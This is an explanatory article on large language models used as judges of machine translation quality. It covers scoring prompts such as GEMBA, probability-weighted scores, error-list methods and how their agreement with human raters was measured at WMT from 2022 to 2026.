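For single segments, a tie is a missed chance to say which translation is better. Suppose human raters rank 100 pairs of translations without any ties, and a judge orders 40 of them correctly, reverses 10 and ties 50. Tau-b is then

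$$\tau_b = \frac{40 - 10}{\sqrt{50 \cdot 100}} \approx 0.42$$

If the judge ordered the tied pairs as accurately as the others, it would get 80 pairs right and 20 wrong, and tau-b would be 0.60. If it ordered them at random, tau-b would fall to 0.30. The judge has to get at least 32 of the 50 tied pairs right for finer scores to improve tau-b.

Kocmi and Federmann suspected that ties were one reason why GPT-4 trailed the best of the trained metrics on single segments. GEMBA-SQM produces fewer ties than GEMBA-DA and has a higher tau in every language pair, which gives this some support. But ties can't be the whole explanation, because the reference-free prompts produce more ties than the versions with a reference and still reach a higher tau for two of the three language pairs.

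Tau can also favour coarse scores. Deutsch and colleagues sorted the scores of MetricX, a trained metric, into a small number of equal-width buckets. This threw away information, but the correlation with human ratings could still rise by a large margin. They had averaged the correlation over source segments, and it is undefined for a segment whose translations all fall into the same bucket. Those segments drop out, so the coarse and fine scores are evaluated on different sets of segments. In another of their examples, one metric gets 1 of 15 pairs wrong and another gets 6 wrong, but the established versions of tau, which ignore correct ties, rate the better metric as about equal or even worse.

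WMT's current measure for segments, accuracy with tie calibration, treats fine-grained scores more fairly. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) explains that the calibration finds the best tie threshold for each metric on each test set and counts scores closer together than that threshold as tied. It can turn a 93 and a 94 into a tie, but it cannot separate two scores of 95, so a judge that gives finer scores has more to gain from it.

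### Weighting scores by their probability

A reply of "5" doesn't show whether 4 was almost as likely, but the model's probabilities for the possible scores do. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, used these probabilities to get finer scores for summaries and dialogue. They had noticed that one score often dominated, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and that models usually gave whole numbers even when asked for decimals.

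G-Eval starts with a description of the task and a criterion, such as coherence. The model first writes its own list of evaluation steps. These steps then become part of the prompt, together with the text to be judged, and the model fills in a form with a score. The final score is the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \cdot s_i$$

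Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the scale and p(sᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to each. The weighting doesn't depend on the other parts of G-Eval, so it would also work with GEMBA-stars. Take two good translations of "Der Hund ist rausgerannt", with invented probabilities:

| Translation | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Reply at temperature zero | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
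| The dog ran outside. | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 5 | 4.90 |
| The dog dashed out. | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 5 | 4.50 |

The replies give both translations the same number of stars, but their weighted scores differ by 0.4 stars. That difference may not reflect quality, since both translations are correct and one wording may just be more common in the model's training data.

The probabilities of the valid scores may not add up to 1, because the model could also begin its reply with something else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the formula that divides each probability by the total for the five scores. Without this step, if only 80% of the probability fell on the digits 1 to 5, "The dog dashed out" would get 3.6 instead of 4.5. This is a practical concern for GEMBA-stars, where some of the probability for four stars may fall on "four" or a row of symbols, so the prompt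 should ask for a single digit.

If the model's interface reports probabilities, the weighted score needs only one reply. GPT-4's interface didn't report them in 2023, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 replies at a temperature of 1 and estimated each score's probability from its share of the replies. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) also uses 20 runs. For the probabilities of "The dog dashed out", an average of 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.13 stars, so it can't reliably separate a 4.5 from a 4.6.

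Probability weighting also works on longer scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it to GPT-4o's 0-to-100 ratings of how safe and how coherent a model's answers are. If GPT-4o gives a 60% probability to a rating of 30 and a 40% probability to a rating of 40, the score is 34. On this scale, the method depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If "95" were two tokens, the probability of the first would cover every number that starts with 9.

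Weighting doesn't improve every measure of agreement. On a set of news summaries, it raised GPT-4's Spearman correlation with human ratings, which compares rank orders, from 0.502 to 0.514, but lowered Kendall's tau from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to how tau treats ties, which are common in the unweighted scores and count as neither concordant nor discordant. That is plausible, but the finer distinctions from weighting may also have been wrong too often to help, as in the example with the coin.

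*Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) describes a way to get finer scores from comparisons. For each news article, the method creates one synthetic summary for every score from 1 to 5. The judge compares the summary under test with each of these and replies "Better", "Worse" or "Similar". Each example's score is multiplied by the probability of "Better" minus the probability of "Worse", and the five results are added. A summary judged better than examples 1 to 3, similar to 4 and worse than 5, each with probability 1, gets 1 + 2 + 3 − 5 = 1. The total can range from −15 to 15. Each text needs five comparisons, and the examples have to be written first.

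### Marking errors before scoring

Another approach is to have the judge find errors and leave the arithmetic to a program. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *GEMBA-MQM*, based their prompt on the guidelines for human MQM annotators. GPT-4 sees the source and the translation, without a reference, and lists the errors by category and severity. The prompt includes three worked examples, which stay the same for every language pair. A program then computes the score:

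$$\text{score} = -25 \cdot (\text{critical}) - 5 \cdot (\text{major}) - 1 \cdot (\text{minor})$$

One reply per segment is enough, but both the prompt and the reply are longer than in GEMBA-DA. In return, the user can see which errors led to the score.

The one serious error in "The dog stayed inside" takes 5 points off the score if the judge labels it major and 25 if it labels it critical. The human ratings have no separate penalty for critical errors. In the WMT 2024 ratings, only the English–Spanish annotators could mark errors as critical, and Freitag and colleagues counted these as major to keep the language pairs consistent. A human and the judge can therefore give the same error scores of −5 and −25 even if they consider it equally severe.

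#### The "locale convention" failure

An early version of the prompt included a "locale convention" category for mistakes in the format of currencies, dates, names, telephone numbers or times. Kocmi and Federmann tried this prompt with GPT-3.5-turbo on Microsoft's internal test data, which covers 15 languages paired with English. The model put 808,702 of the 2.49 million errors it marked, or 32%, into this category.

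Many of the errors the model marked weren't translation errors. One Czech sentence gave the admission to a monument as 16.50 euros, and the English translation did too, but the model marked "euros" as a currency error. Kocmi and Federmann assume it did this because the source text was Czech and the Czech Republic doesn't use euros.

They removed the locale category instead of explaining it better. The total number of marked errors fell by about 375,000, a little under half the number previously marked as locale errors. The rest seem to have moved to other categories, mostly terminology, which grew from about 17,000 errors to 290,000. It isn't clear that these were real errors either. Removing the category improved the ranking of systems for Czech and German by 1.7 percentage points, but made it 0.2 points worse across all 15 languages and 3.3 points worse on the WMT 2022 data. A category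 can evidently help rank systems even when many of its marks are wrong, so a good ranking doesn't prove that the error list is accurate.

#### Errors that aren't in the text

Newer judges also mark errors that don't exist. Guttmann and colleagues asked for the exact words of each error, so that a program could delete any error whose quoted words did not appear in the translation. When a model listed the same error under several severities, the program kept only the most serious listing. A separate tool repaired replies with broken formatting.

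| Judge | Errors deleted, Czech–German | English–Italian | English–Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 50.4% | 45.1% | 36.7% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 33.0% | 30.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.9% | 12.6% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.9% | 3.6% | 4.7% |

These judges gave a separate score from 0 to 100, so deleting errors didn't change it. Deleting errors would change a score calculated with GEMBA-MQM's formula. An error listed three times, as critical, major and minor, would subtract 31 points instead of 25, and an invented critical error would subtract 25. The check can't catch a false complaint about words that do occur in the translation, such as the one about euros.

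#### GEMBA-ESA

Freitag and colleagues describe GEMBA-ESA as a two-step prompt that follows the human ESA protocol. The judge first marks the errors, then sets a score from 0 to 100 itself instead of applying fixed weights. The same major error can therefore lower the score more in a short sentence than in a long paragraph. However, every segment needs a second step, and the final score cannot be traced to a formula.

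*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) used GEMBA-ESA with two judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. The prompt names the target language, because reference-free metrics can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. For English to Egyptian Arabic, the systems' averages ranged from 23.2 to 84.5 with GPT-4.1 and from 27.9 to 80.0 with Command A. A simple average of the two would give GPT-4.1 more influence, because its scores are more spread out.

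To combine these scores with those of other metrics, Kocmi and colleagues first put each metric on a common scale:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{\text{maximum} - \text{25th percentile}}$$

Here x is a system's average score. Suppose five systems get 90, 88, 84, 80 and 30. The median is 84 and the 25th percentile is 80, so the scaled scores are 0.6, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −5.4. Under the more common method, which sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, the one bad system would squeeze the four good ones into the range from 0.83 to 1.

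### Ten judgments per segment

Repeating a judgment at temperature zero adds nothing if the reply is always the same, but at higher temperatures the replies differ and a program can combine them. *GEMBA-MQM V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025) combines replies from GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.4. The metric, also known as GEMBA V2, uses the weights of GEMBA-MQM, except that a minor punctuation error has a weight of only 0.1. The judge receives the full source document as context and replies in a structured format with a short description of each error.

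Each segment gets ten judgments. A program removes scores more than two standard deviations from the mean and sorts the rest from best to worst. It then takes a *reciprocal-rank weighted average*, in which the best score has a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on:

$$\text{RRWA} = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} \frac{1}{r} \, s_{(r)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{n} \frac{1}{r}}$$

where s₍ᵣ₎ is the score at rank r and n is the number of scores left.

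Junczys-Dowmunt gives an example from WMT 2024, a headline about an artist's "depictions of land, water". The German translation turned part of it into a "water center". Five of the ten judgments listed one major and one minor error, for a score of −6. Three listed a second major error, for a score of −11. The other two listed critical errors and scored −50 and −55.

The program removes only −55. The two extreme scores make the standard deviation so large that −50 just stays within the limit. The rest of the calculation is

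$$\frac{-6\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{5}\right) - 11\left(\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{7} + \tfrac{1}{8}\right) - \tfrac{50}{9}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{9}} \approx \frac{-24.04}{2.83} \approx -8.5$$

A plain average of the same nine scores would be about −12.6. The weighted average is deliberately closer to the mild judgments because language models tend to report errors that aren't there. With ten scores, the best one has 34% of the weight and the best three have 63%. Taking only the best score would ignore a real error if the judge missed it even once. If the judge tended to overlook errors instead, the weighted average would favour the wrong replies.

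The headline's scores differ by 49 points, and for some segments the gap between the best and worst judgment reached several hundred. Human MQM scores can't vary nearly as much. Under the 2021 rules, which count at most five errors per segment, the lowest possible score is −25. A judge's score of −300 for one segment lowers a system's average as much as scores of −6 for 50 segments. GEMBA V2 did better on single segments than on whole systems, so Junczys-Dowmunt suspects that the error weights don't suit simple averaging.

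Averaging ten judgments also produces fewer ties. A single MQM score is a sum of a few fixed penalties, so the same totals recur, while the weighted average can take many values between them.

The benefit is mainly in segment scores. On the WMT 2024 segments, the combined score agreed with human ratings at least as well as every listed single run in all three language pairs. Some single runs did better at ranking systems, where averaging over segments already removes most of the randomness. In English–Spanish, four of the nine listed runs beat the combined score on this task.

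Repeating judgments can't correct for changes in the model itself. In December 2024, GPT-4o gave Junczys-Dowmunt results similar to those of GPT-4.1-mini. By May 2025 its results had become too poor to use for the task, and only returning to an older, fixed version restored them.

### The cost of finer scores

The number of replies gives a rough idea of what each method would cost on a test set the size of WMT 2022's.

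| Method | Replies per segment | Replies for 106,758 segments |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-DA, SQM or stars | 1 | 106,758 |
| Probability weighting, probabilities available | 1 | 106,758 |
| Probability weighting, 20 samples | 20 | 2,135,160 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 1, with a list of errors | 106,758 |
| GEMBA-ESA | 2, one for each step | 213,516 |
| GEMBA V2 | 10, each with a list of errors | 1,067,580 |

The real difference is larger for the methods that list errors, because their prompts and replies are longer. GEMBA V2 also includes the whole source document in each prompt. Guttmann and colleagues cite the cost of its ten runs as a reason for their design, which returns the score, the errors, suggested corrections and an edited translation in a single reply.

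One plain score per segment is usually enough to rank systems. To rank single segments, probability weighting takes the least computation if the model reports its probabilities. Error lists are worth producing when someone will read them, for example to correct the translations. Ten judgments make the most sense for a small number of segments where each score matters.

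## How well the scores agree with human raters

### The 2023 experiment

When Kocmi and Federmann tested their prompts on the WMT 2022 translations, agreement with the human MQM ratings depended mostly on the model. GPT-2 and Ada never gave usable scores. The table shows the share of the 274 system pairs that each of the other seven models ordered correctly across the eight prompts.

| Model | Average of eight prompts | Worst prompt | Best prompt |
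|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage (GPT-3) | 48.4% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Curie (GPT-3) | 48.2% | 37.2% | 61.7% |
| Davinci-002 (GPT-3.5) | 83.0% | 78.1% | 88.3% |
| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 81.0% | 87.2% |
| Davinci-003 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 88.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 83.3% | 62.0% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 87.6% | 91.2% |

Babbage and Curie usually replied in the right format, but they ranked the systems no better than chance. Agreement with human raters rose sharply with Davinci-002, and the four models of the GPT-3.5 generation differed by little more than a point on average. GPT-4 scored another five points higher. It was also much less sensitive to the prompt, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo fell to 62.0% with the reference-free class prompt.

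The best earlier metric, MetricX XXL, got 85.0% of pairs right. GPT-4 beat that with every prompt, and reached 89.8% with GEMBA-DA and a reference (246 correct pairs against 233). The gap was wider among reference-free metrics, where GPT-4 reached 87.6% and COMETKiwi, a trained metric, reached 78.8%. OpenAI said its models' training data ended in September 2021, more than a year before WMT released these test sets, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the ratings.

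On single segments, GPT-4 had no such lead. The last three columns give Kendall's tau.

| Metric | System pairs | English–German | English–Russian | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-DA, GPT-4 | 89.8% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| MetricX XXL | 85.0% | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| COMET-22 | 83.9% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| GEMBA-DA[noref], Davinci-003 | 86.1% | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| chrF | 73.4% | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

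Without a reference, Davinci-003's segment scores for English–German agreed with the human ratings less well than those of chrF, which just counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference. But over all three language pairs, Davinci-003 without a reference ordered 86.1% of system pairs correctly, compared with 73.4% for chrF.

### Why noisy scores can still rank systems

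A judge's mistakes on single segments matter little for the ranking of systems if they are random, and a great deal if they always favour the same system. Suppose that system A is better than system B by one point on every segment, and that the judge's estimate of this difference is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that the judge puts A first after n segments is

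$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where d is the average difference the judge sees (here 1), σ is the standard deviation (here 15) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose that the judge also likes B's style and gives it 1.5 points too many each time. Then d is −0.5.

| Segments | Random errors only | Random errors and a bias towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 49% |
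| 100 | 75% | 37% |
| 500 | 93% | 23% |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | 7% |

The first judge is very unreliable on one segment but almost always right over 2,000, about the size of the WMT 2022 test sets. The second judge becomes more likely to give the wrong answer as segments are added.

This probably explains the odd case above. A system that paraphrases freely consistently gets lower chrF scores because its correct wordings don't match the reference. Davinci-003 made many scoring mistakes, but they seem to have been spread more evenly across the systems.

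### A blind test and a larger one

At WMT 2023, organisers tested the metrics on translations and ratings that no participant had seen, and Hebrew–English replaced English–Russian as one of the language pairs. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list errors, put 96.5% of system pairs in the same order as the human raters, the highest figure in the task according to Kocmi and Federmann. The trained metric XCOMET-Ensemble scored 95.2%, which left the two statistically tied for first.

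WMT's overall measure that year gave equal weight to system-level accuracy, system-level Pearson correlation and two segment-level measures. GEMBA-MQM scored 0.802 and placed in the third cluster, behind XCOMET-Ensemble with 0.825. Kocmi and Federmann object to using Pearson correlation for systems, because one very bad system can decide the result when there are as few as 12, and because the relation between judge scores and MQM scores may not be linear. Their objection is fair, but it applies to only a quarter of the measure. The segment-level results, which make up half, are harder to dismiss because GPT-4 had also failed to lead on segments the year before.

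On the WMT 2022 data, GEMBA-MQM ordered 89.4% of pairs correctly, slightly more than GEMBA-DA did without a reference. The error-analysis prompt of Lu and colleagues also reached 89.4% without a reference, using the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. Asking the model to identify errors apparently made up for some of the difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

Kocmi and Federmann also tested GEMBA-MQM on a much larger Microsoft collection of 4,468 system pairs, covering 15 languages paired with English. In this test, the broadest of those from 2023, GEMBA-MQM on GPT-3.5-turbo scored 78.4%, while COMETKiwi, a small trained metric, scored 79.9%. They had no GPT-4 results for this data but assumed that GPT-4 would have done better. On the 734 Czech and German pairs, GEMBA-MQM led by 83.0% to 81.3%. The comparison may also have favored COMETKiwi, because the human scores came from direct assessment,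 the kind of rating on which it was trained, whereas GEMBA-MQM follows a different protocol.

### What WMT 2025 measured

In the 2025 task, Lavie and colleagues compared 12 general-purpose models using the same prompt, alongside GEMBA V2 and the older metrics. Their two measures need exact definitions.

*Soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA) compares how sure the human scores and the metric's scores are about each pair of systems:

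$$\text{SPA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \left|p^{\,h}_{ij} - p^{\,m}_{ij}\right|\right)$$

N is the number of system pairs. The p-values come from a one-sided test of whether system i is better than system j, run once on the human scores (h) and once on the metric's scores (m). A value near 0 means i is clearly ahead, a value near 1 means j is clearly ahead, and 0.5 means there is no visible difference. If the p-value for a pair is 0.30 on the human scores and 0.60 on the metric's, ordinary pairwise accuracy counts the pair as a mistake. SPA gives a credit of 0.70, because neither set of scores shows a clear lead. If the values were 0.01 and 0.99, the credit would be only 0.02.

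For segments, the organisers used accuracy with tie calibration:

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

C, D, T_h and T_m mean the same as in tau-b, and T_hm is the number of pairs that tie in both sets of scores. Only translations of the same source segment are paired. The pairs are counted after the calibration turns small differences in the metric's scores into ties.

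These are the results for the 14 language pairs with references. The rank is a significance cluster, so several metrics can share one.

| Metric | Systems (SPA) | Rank | Segments (accuracy) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 1 | 0.489 | 18 |
| TASER-Ref (o3) | 0.846 | 1 | 0.549 | 5 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 2 | 0.352 | 31 |
| GEMBA V2 (GPT-4.1-mini) | 0.811 | 3 | 0.533 | 9 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 4 | 0.558 | 1 |
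| chrF | 0.789 | 4 | 0.554 | 2 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 9 | 0.530 | 10 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 9 | 0.539 | 8 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 16 | 0.494 | 17 |
| Sentinel-src | 0.509 | 19 | 0.193 | 37 |

GPT-4.1, scoring without a reference, agreed best with human raters on systems but was mediocre on segments. YiSi-1, which compares a translation with the reference using word embeddings, agreed best on segments, followed by chrF. The organisers call this surprising; trained metrics had outperformed both in recent years.

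### Why the segment scores were so poor

Lavie and colleagues offer several possible reasons. They had selected source texts that are hard to translate. The segments were paragraphs instead of sentences, so each language pair had fewer of them. The task also covered more languages than before, and the quality of the translations varied widely. None of these reasons applies only to language models, though, and the organisers say that the result needs further analysis.

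The two sentinel metrics point to another cause. WMT includes them as a check because each lacks information that a real metric needs. Sentinel-src uses only the source text, so it gives all translations of a segment the same score. It gets a pair right only when the human scores tie, so its score of 0.193 implies that about 19% of pairs were tied. A metric that never gave ties and ordered pairs at random would get half of the other 81% right, for a score of about 0.40.

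Claude 4 scored 0.352 on single segments, below that guesser, yet it was among the best at ranking systems. It probably gave the same score to many translations that people told apart, since a judge that ranks systems so well can hardly be wrong more often than right on segments. Every such tie counts as an error, and the calibration can add ties but can't break them. GEMBA V2's results fit this explanation. It runs on a smaller model than GPT-4.1 but combines ten judgments into a finer score, and it did clearly better than GPT-4.1 on segments (0.533 against 0.489) but worse on systems.

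Sentinel-cand uses neither the source nor a reference, so it can't measure whether a translation has the right meaning. It still scored slightly above GPT-4.1 on segments, ranking 17th to GPT-4.1's 18th. This casts doubt on the segment-level test, so GPT-4.1's rank is weak evidence that it can't judge a paragraph.

### What else moved the 2025 rankings

Developers often tune translation systems on an automatic metric, usually a version of COMET, and those systems then get higher COMET scores than their quality warrants. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's agreement with human raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's fell from 0.849 to 0.840. Part of the language models' lead over trained metrics therefore existed because few developers had optimised for them. That advantage will shrink as developers train translation systems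 on language models' scores.

References improved agreement with human raters where a direct comparison is possible. TASER, a metric that has OpenAI's reasoning model o3 evaluate a translation, scored 0.846 on systems and 0.549 on segments with a reference, and 0.833 and 0.499 without one. This limits the case for reference-free prompts, because the gain is small for ranking systems but sizable for segments, at least when professionals have written the references from scratch.

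The organisers also compared language pairs with good and bad references. YiSi-1's system-level result was 0.163 lower where the human raters had placed the reference in the middle of the field, as for English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, than where they had placed it first. chrF's result was 0.152 lower and GPT-4.1's only 0.030 lower, but several small models gained, with Llama 3.1 8B up by 0.199. These models never saw a reference, so a bad one can't have helped them, although Lavie and colleagues read the gains as the expected counterpart to the losses. The gains may instead reflect the languages involved, since the pairs with the best references included English–Estonian and English–Icelandic, and a small model probably handles Russian and Chinese far better than Estonian and Icelandic. This difference may also have affected the string metrics.

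The English–Italian and English–Maasai pairs had no references. GEMBA V2 scored highest at the system level with 0.764, ahead of TASER-Ref with 0.738 and GPT-4.1 with 0.725. At the segment level it scored 0.512, behind TASER-Ref with 0.528 and MetricX-25 with 0.514. Leading at the system level on two pairs with such different target languages is weak evidence for preferring GEMBA V2 whenever references are missing.

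#### Comparing the years

GEMBA's lead over the oldest metrics in ordinary pairwise accuracy has varied a good deal between GEMBA-DA on GPT-4 in 2022, GEMBA-MQM in 2023 and GEMBA V2 in 2025.

| | WMT 2022 | WMT 2023 | WMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA | 89.8% | 96.5% | 81.5% |
| chrF | 73.4% | 85.2% | 78.3% |
| BLEU | 70.8% | 85.9% | 76.7% |

The rise to 96.5% is due more to the test than to GEMBA, since BLEU gained 15 points in the same year. An accuracy is meaningful only in comparison with those of other metrics on the same data. GEMBA's lead over BLEU fell from 19 points to 11 and then to 5. The judge model also changed, and in 2025 GPT-4.1 led BLEU by 8 points with a single judgment per segment.

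#### How large a lead has to be

Lavie and colleagues used the 14 language pairs to estimate how large the gap between two systems' scores must be before human scores are likely to differ too. A lead of 1.5 points in GPT-4.1's scores had an 80% probability of being statistically significant in those scores, but the lead had to be 6.1 points for an 80% probability that the human scores also differed significantly. The two thresholds were 0.71 and 2.1 for GEMBA V2, which has its own scale, and 0.87 and 3.0 for BLEU.

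A GPT-4.1 lead of three points is therefore likely to be statistically significant, but human raters are still quite likely not to confirm it. The thresholds for one judge don't apply to another. With the same prompt, Command A needed a lead of only 2.8 points where GPT-4.1 needed 6.1. The organisers add that such a table can't replace a significance test or a human evaluation.

### WMT 2026

WMT26 (2026) changed the human rating method again, to contrastive ESA, in which raters see three translations on screen at once. It covered 21 language pairs and asked teams with limited computing power to prioritize eight of them, including English to Icelandic, Indonesian and Northern Sámi.

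The segment measure also changed. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) proposed *Pairwise Difference Pearson* (PDP). For each pair of translations of the same segment, PDP subtracts one score from the other, then correlates the human differences with the metric's differences over the whole test set. Unlike tau or accuracy, it accounts for the size of each difference.

The four dog translations from the explanation of Kendall's tau show the effect. The tutorial scores were 100, 80, 20 and 5, and the invented judge gave 95, 95, 10 and 20. The judge tied one pair and reversed another, so its accuracy was 67% and its tau-b 0.55. The score differences correlate at 0.96 if each pair counts in both directions. The judge scored the two good translations far above the two bad ones, and its two mistakes concerned small gaps. Judges like this one, including language models that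 score in steps of five, get a much higher score from PDP than from accuracy or tau-b.

*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces results for the eight priority pairs from the WMT 2026 findings.

| Metric | Reference | Segments (PDP) | Systems (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| bytepop_pro10 (ensemble) | Yes | 0.733 | 0.918 |
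| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The 2025 pattern reversed in 2026. On segments, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol are far ahead of chrF, while on systems the gap is only about 0.03. Better models could explain the change, as could the new measure, which penalizes ties less severely, and the side-by-side display, which may have made the human scores more consistent. The table doesn't show how much each contributed. It does show that in 2026 a strong general-purpose model without a reference agreed with people better than any older metric listed, on both segments and systems.

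Tencent's researchers then ran their own judge, TransRubric, on the same data. TransRubric gives a language model a list of criteria and asks it to mark each problem with a type and a severity, and to give a score from 0 to 100. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the model, it reached 0.744 on segments and 0.920 on systems, compared with 0.736 and 0.924 for the plain Gemini entry. The criteria made almost no difference to agreement with human raters, though users can see from the marked problems what is wrong with a translation.

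### Which model to use as a judge

GEMBA's agreement with human raters varies with the model that runs it. The entry gemba-poly, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, scored below chrF at the segment level. In 2025, with the same prompt for all 12 models, system-level agreement ranged from 0.527 for Mistral 7B to 0.849 for GPT-4.1. Larger models did not always agree better. Command A scored 0.812, above the much larger DeepSeek V3 (0.797) and Qwen3 235B (0.790), and Llama 4 Maverick scored only 0.730.

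A model can also do well at one level, segments or systems, and not at the other. *TQLite* (2026) reports a comparison of models on the WMT 2022 data, all given the GEMBA-MQM prompt with the same three worked examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash surpassed GPT-4 on Chinese–English segments but lagged behind other models at ranking systems. Among open models, the Gemma 3 family was clearly ahead and the Qwen 3 models did poorly. Qwen3 235B ranked respectably at WMT 2025 when prompted for a score, so the Qwen 3 family's poor results may come from the task of listing errors or from its smaller models.

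Small open models are now a serious option for ranking systems. Guttmann and colleagues found that models of up to 30 billion parameters correlated better with human ratings of systems than traditional neural metrics and fine-tuned models did. The WMT 2026 findings paper is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators" in the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. Kocmi and Federmann pointed out in 2023 that open models also make results easier to repeat later, because their weights stay the same, while a company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time.

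### How well people agree with each other

Guttmann and colleagues also report that their judges correlated with human system scores more strongly than human annotators agreed with each other. This is weaker evidence for the judges than it appears, because two annotators each add their own noise to the comparison. A judge with little random error can agree with one annotator more closely than a second annotator does, even if the judge's scores contain a bias that neither annotator has.

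The Tencent team compared human and model scores more directly. Ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each of 217 source texts. English translation experts revised these scores, and the average of the revised scores served as the gold standard. TransRubric, this time with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.5 as judges, scored each translation ten times.

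The judge agreed with the gold standard on 59.9% of the 651 pairs of translations of the same text. The ten annotators averaged 54.7%, and the best reached 61.3%. The comparison favours the annotators because the gold standard started from their own scores, so it is a good result for the judge that only three of them did better.

A second result from the same experiment deserves less weight because it compares ten different people with ten runs of one model. The ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points among the annotators and 3.3 points among the judge's runs, and the *Hy-MT3* report concludes from this that the judge is far more consistent than people. A fair comparison would have one annotator score the same text repeatedly, or ten different models score it once each.

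Neither the judge nor the best annotator matched the gold standard on much more than 60% of pairs. Modern translations of the same text are often so close in quality that people disagree about which is better. A single judgment by a person or a model gives modest help in choosing between two translations.

### Languages with little training text

The 2023 tests covered only languages with plenty of training text. WMT 2025 provided some evidence on other languages. In its data, some systems had failed completely for particular languages. They wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin script instead of Cyrillic.

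Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if the first annotator scored it below 10 out of 100. They then measured how well each metric identified these translations, using the score threshold that worked best for that metric. The table gives the F1 values.

| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Estonian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% | 24% | 46% | 13% |
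| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% | 23% | 54% | 15% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% | 19% | 49% | 16% |
| GEMBA V2 | 76% | 25% | 29% | 13% | 47% | 14% |
| Sentinel-src | 76% | 18% | 8% | 14% | 26% | 13% |

The last row shows the level a metric can reach without using the translations at all. For Egyptian Arabic that level is 76%, because so many translations were catastrophic that a metric could reach it by flagging every one. GEMBA V2 did no better, and Claude 4 did only slightly better. For Bhojpuri and Serbian, the second annotator did much better than every model. For Russian, where catastrophic translations were rare, even the two annotators disagreed about which ones were catastrophic.

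GPT-4.1 detected the Serbian failures far more often than GEMBA V2 (74% against 29%). They differ in both model size and prompt, so the cause is uncertain. Listing translation errors may be a poor way to score a text whose sentences are all correct but in the wrong script. Naming the required language, dialect and script in the prompt is an easy precaution.

How hard a rare language is for a judge depends partly on whether the translation is from it or into it. The strong judge in the study of Pali translations was good at spotting major errors, but it only had to read Pali and evaluate English. To evaluate a translation into Maasai or Bhojpuri, a judge must know the rare language's grammar and idiom well.

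Developers nonetheless use GEMBA for languages in which nobody has compared its scores with human ratings. *Hy-MT3* reports GEMBA scores from the open model GPT-OSS-120B for translation between Mandarin and each of Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese. On this test, Claude Opus 5.5 and the largest Hy-MT3 model both average 70.17 with GEMBA, but TransRubric puts Claude almost seven points ahead, at 90.62 against 83.85. Without human ratings for these languages, nobody can tell which metric is right.

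### Agreement outside translation

Agreement with human raters is easier to reach for translation in one respect, because the source text determines what the output should mean, whereas judgments of summaries and chat answers depend more on taste. On news summaries, G-Eval's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings. This was higher than older automatic metrics achieved in 2023, but it is still moderate, and it measures agreement on individual summaries rather than on whole systems.

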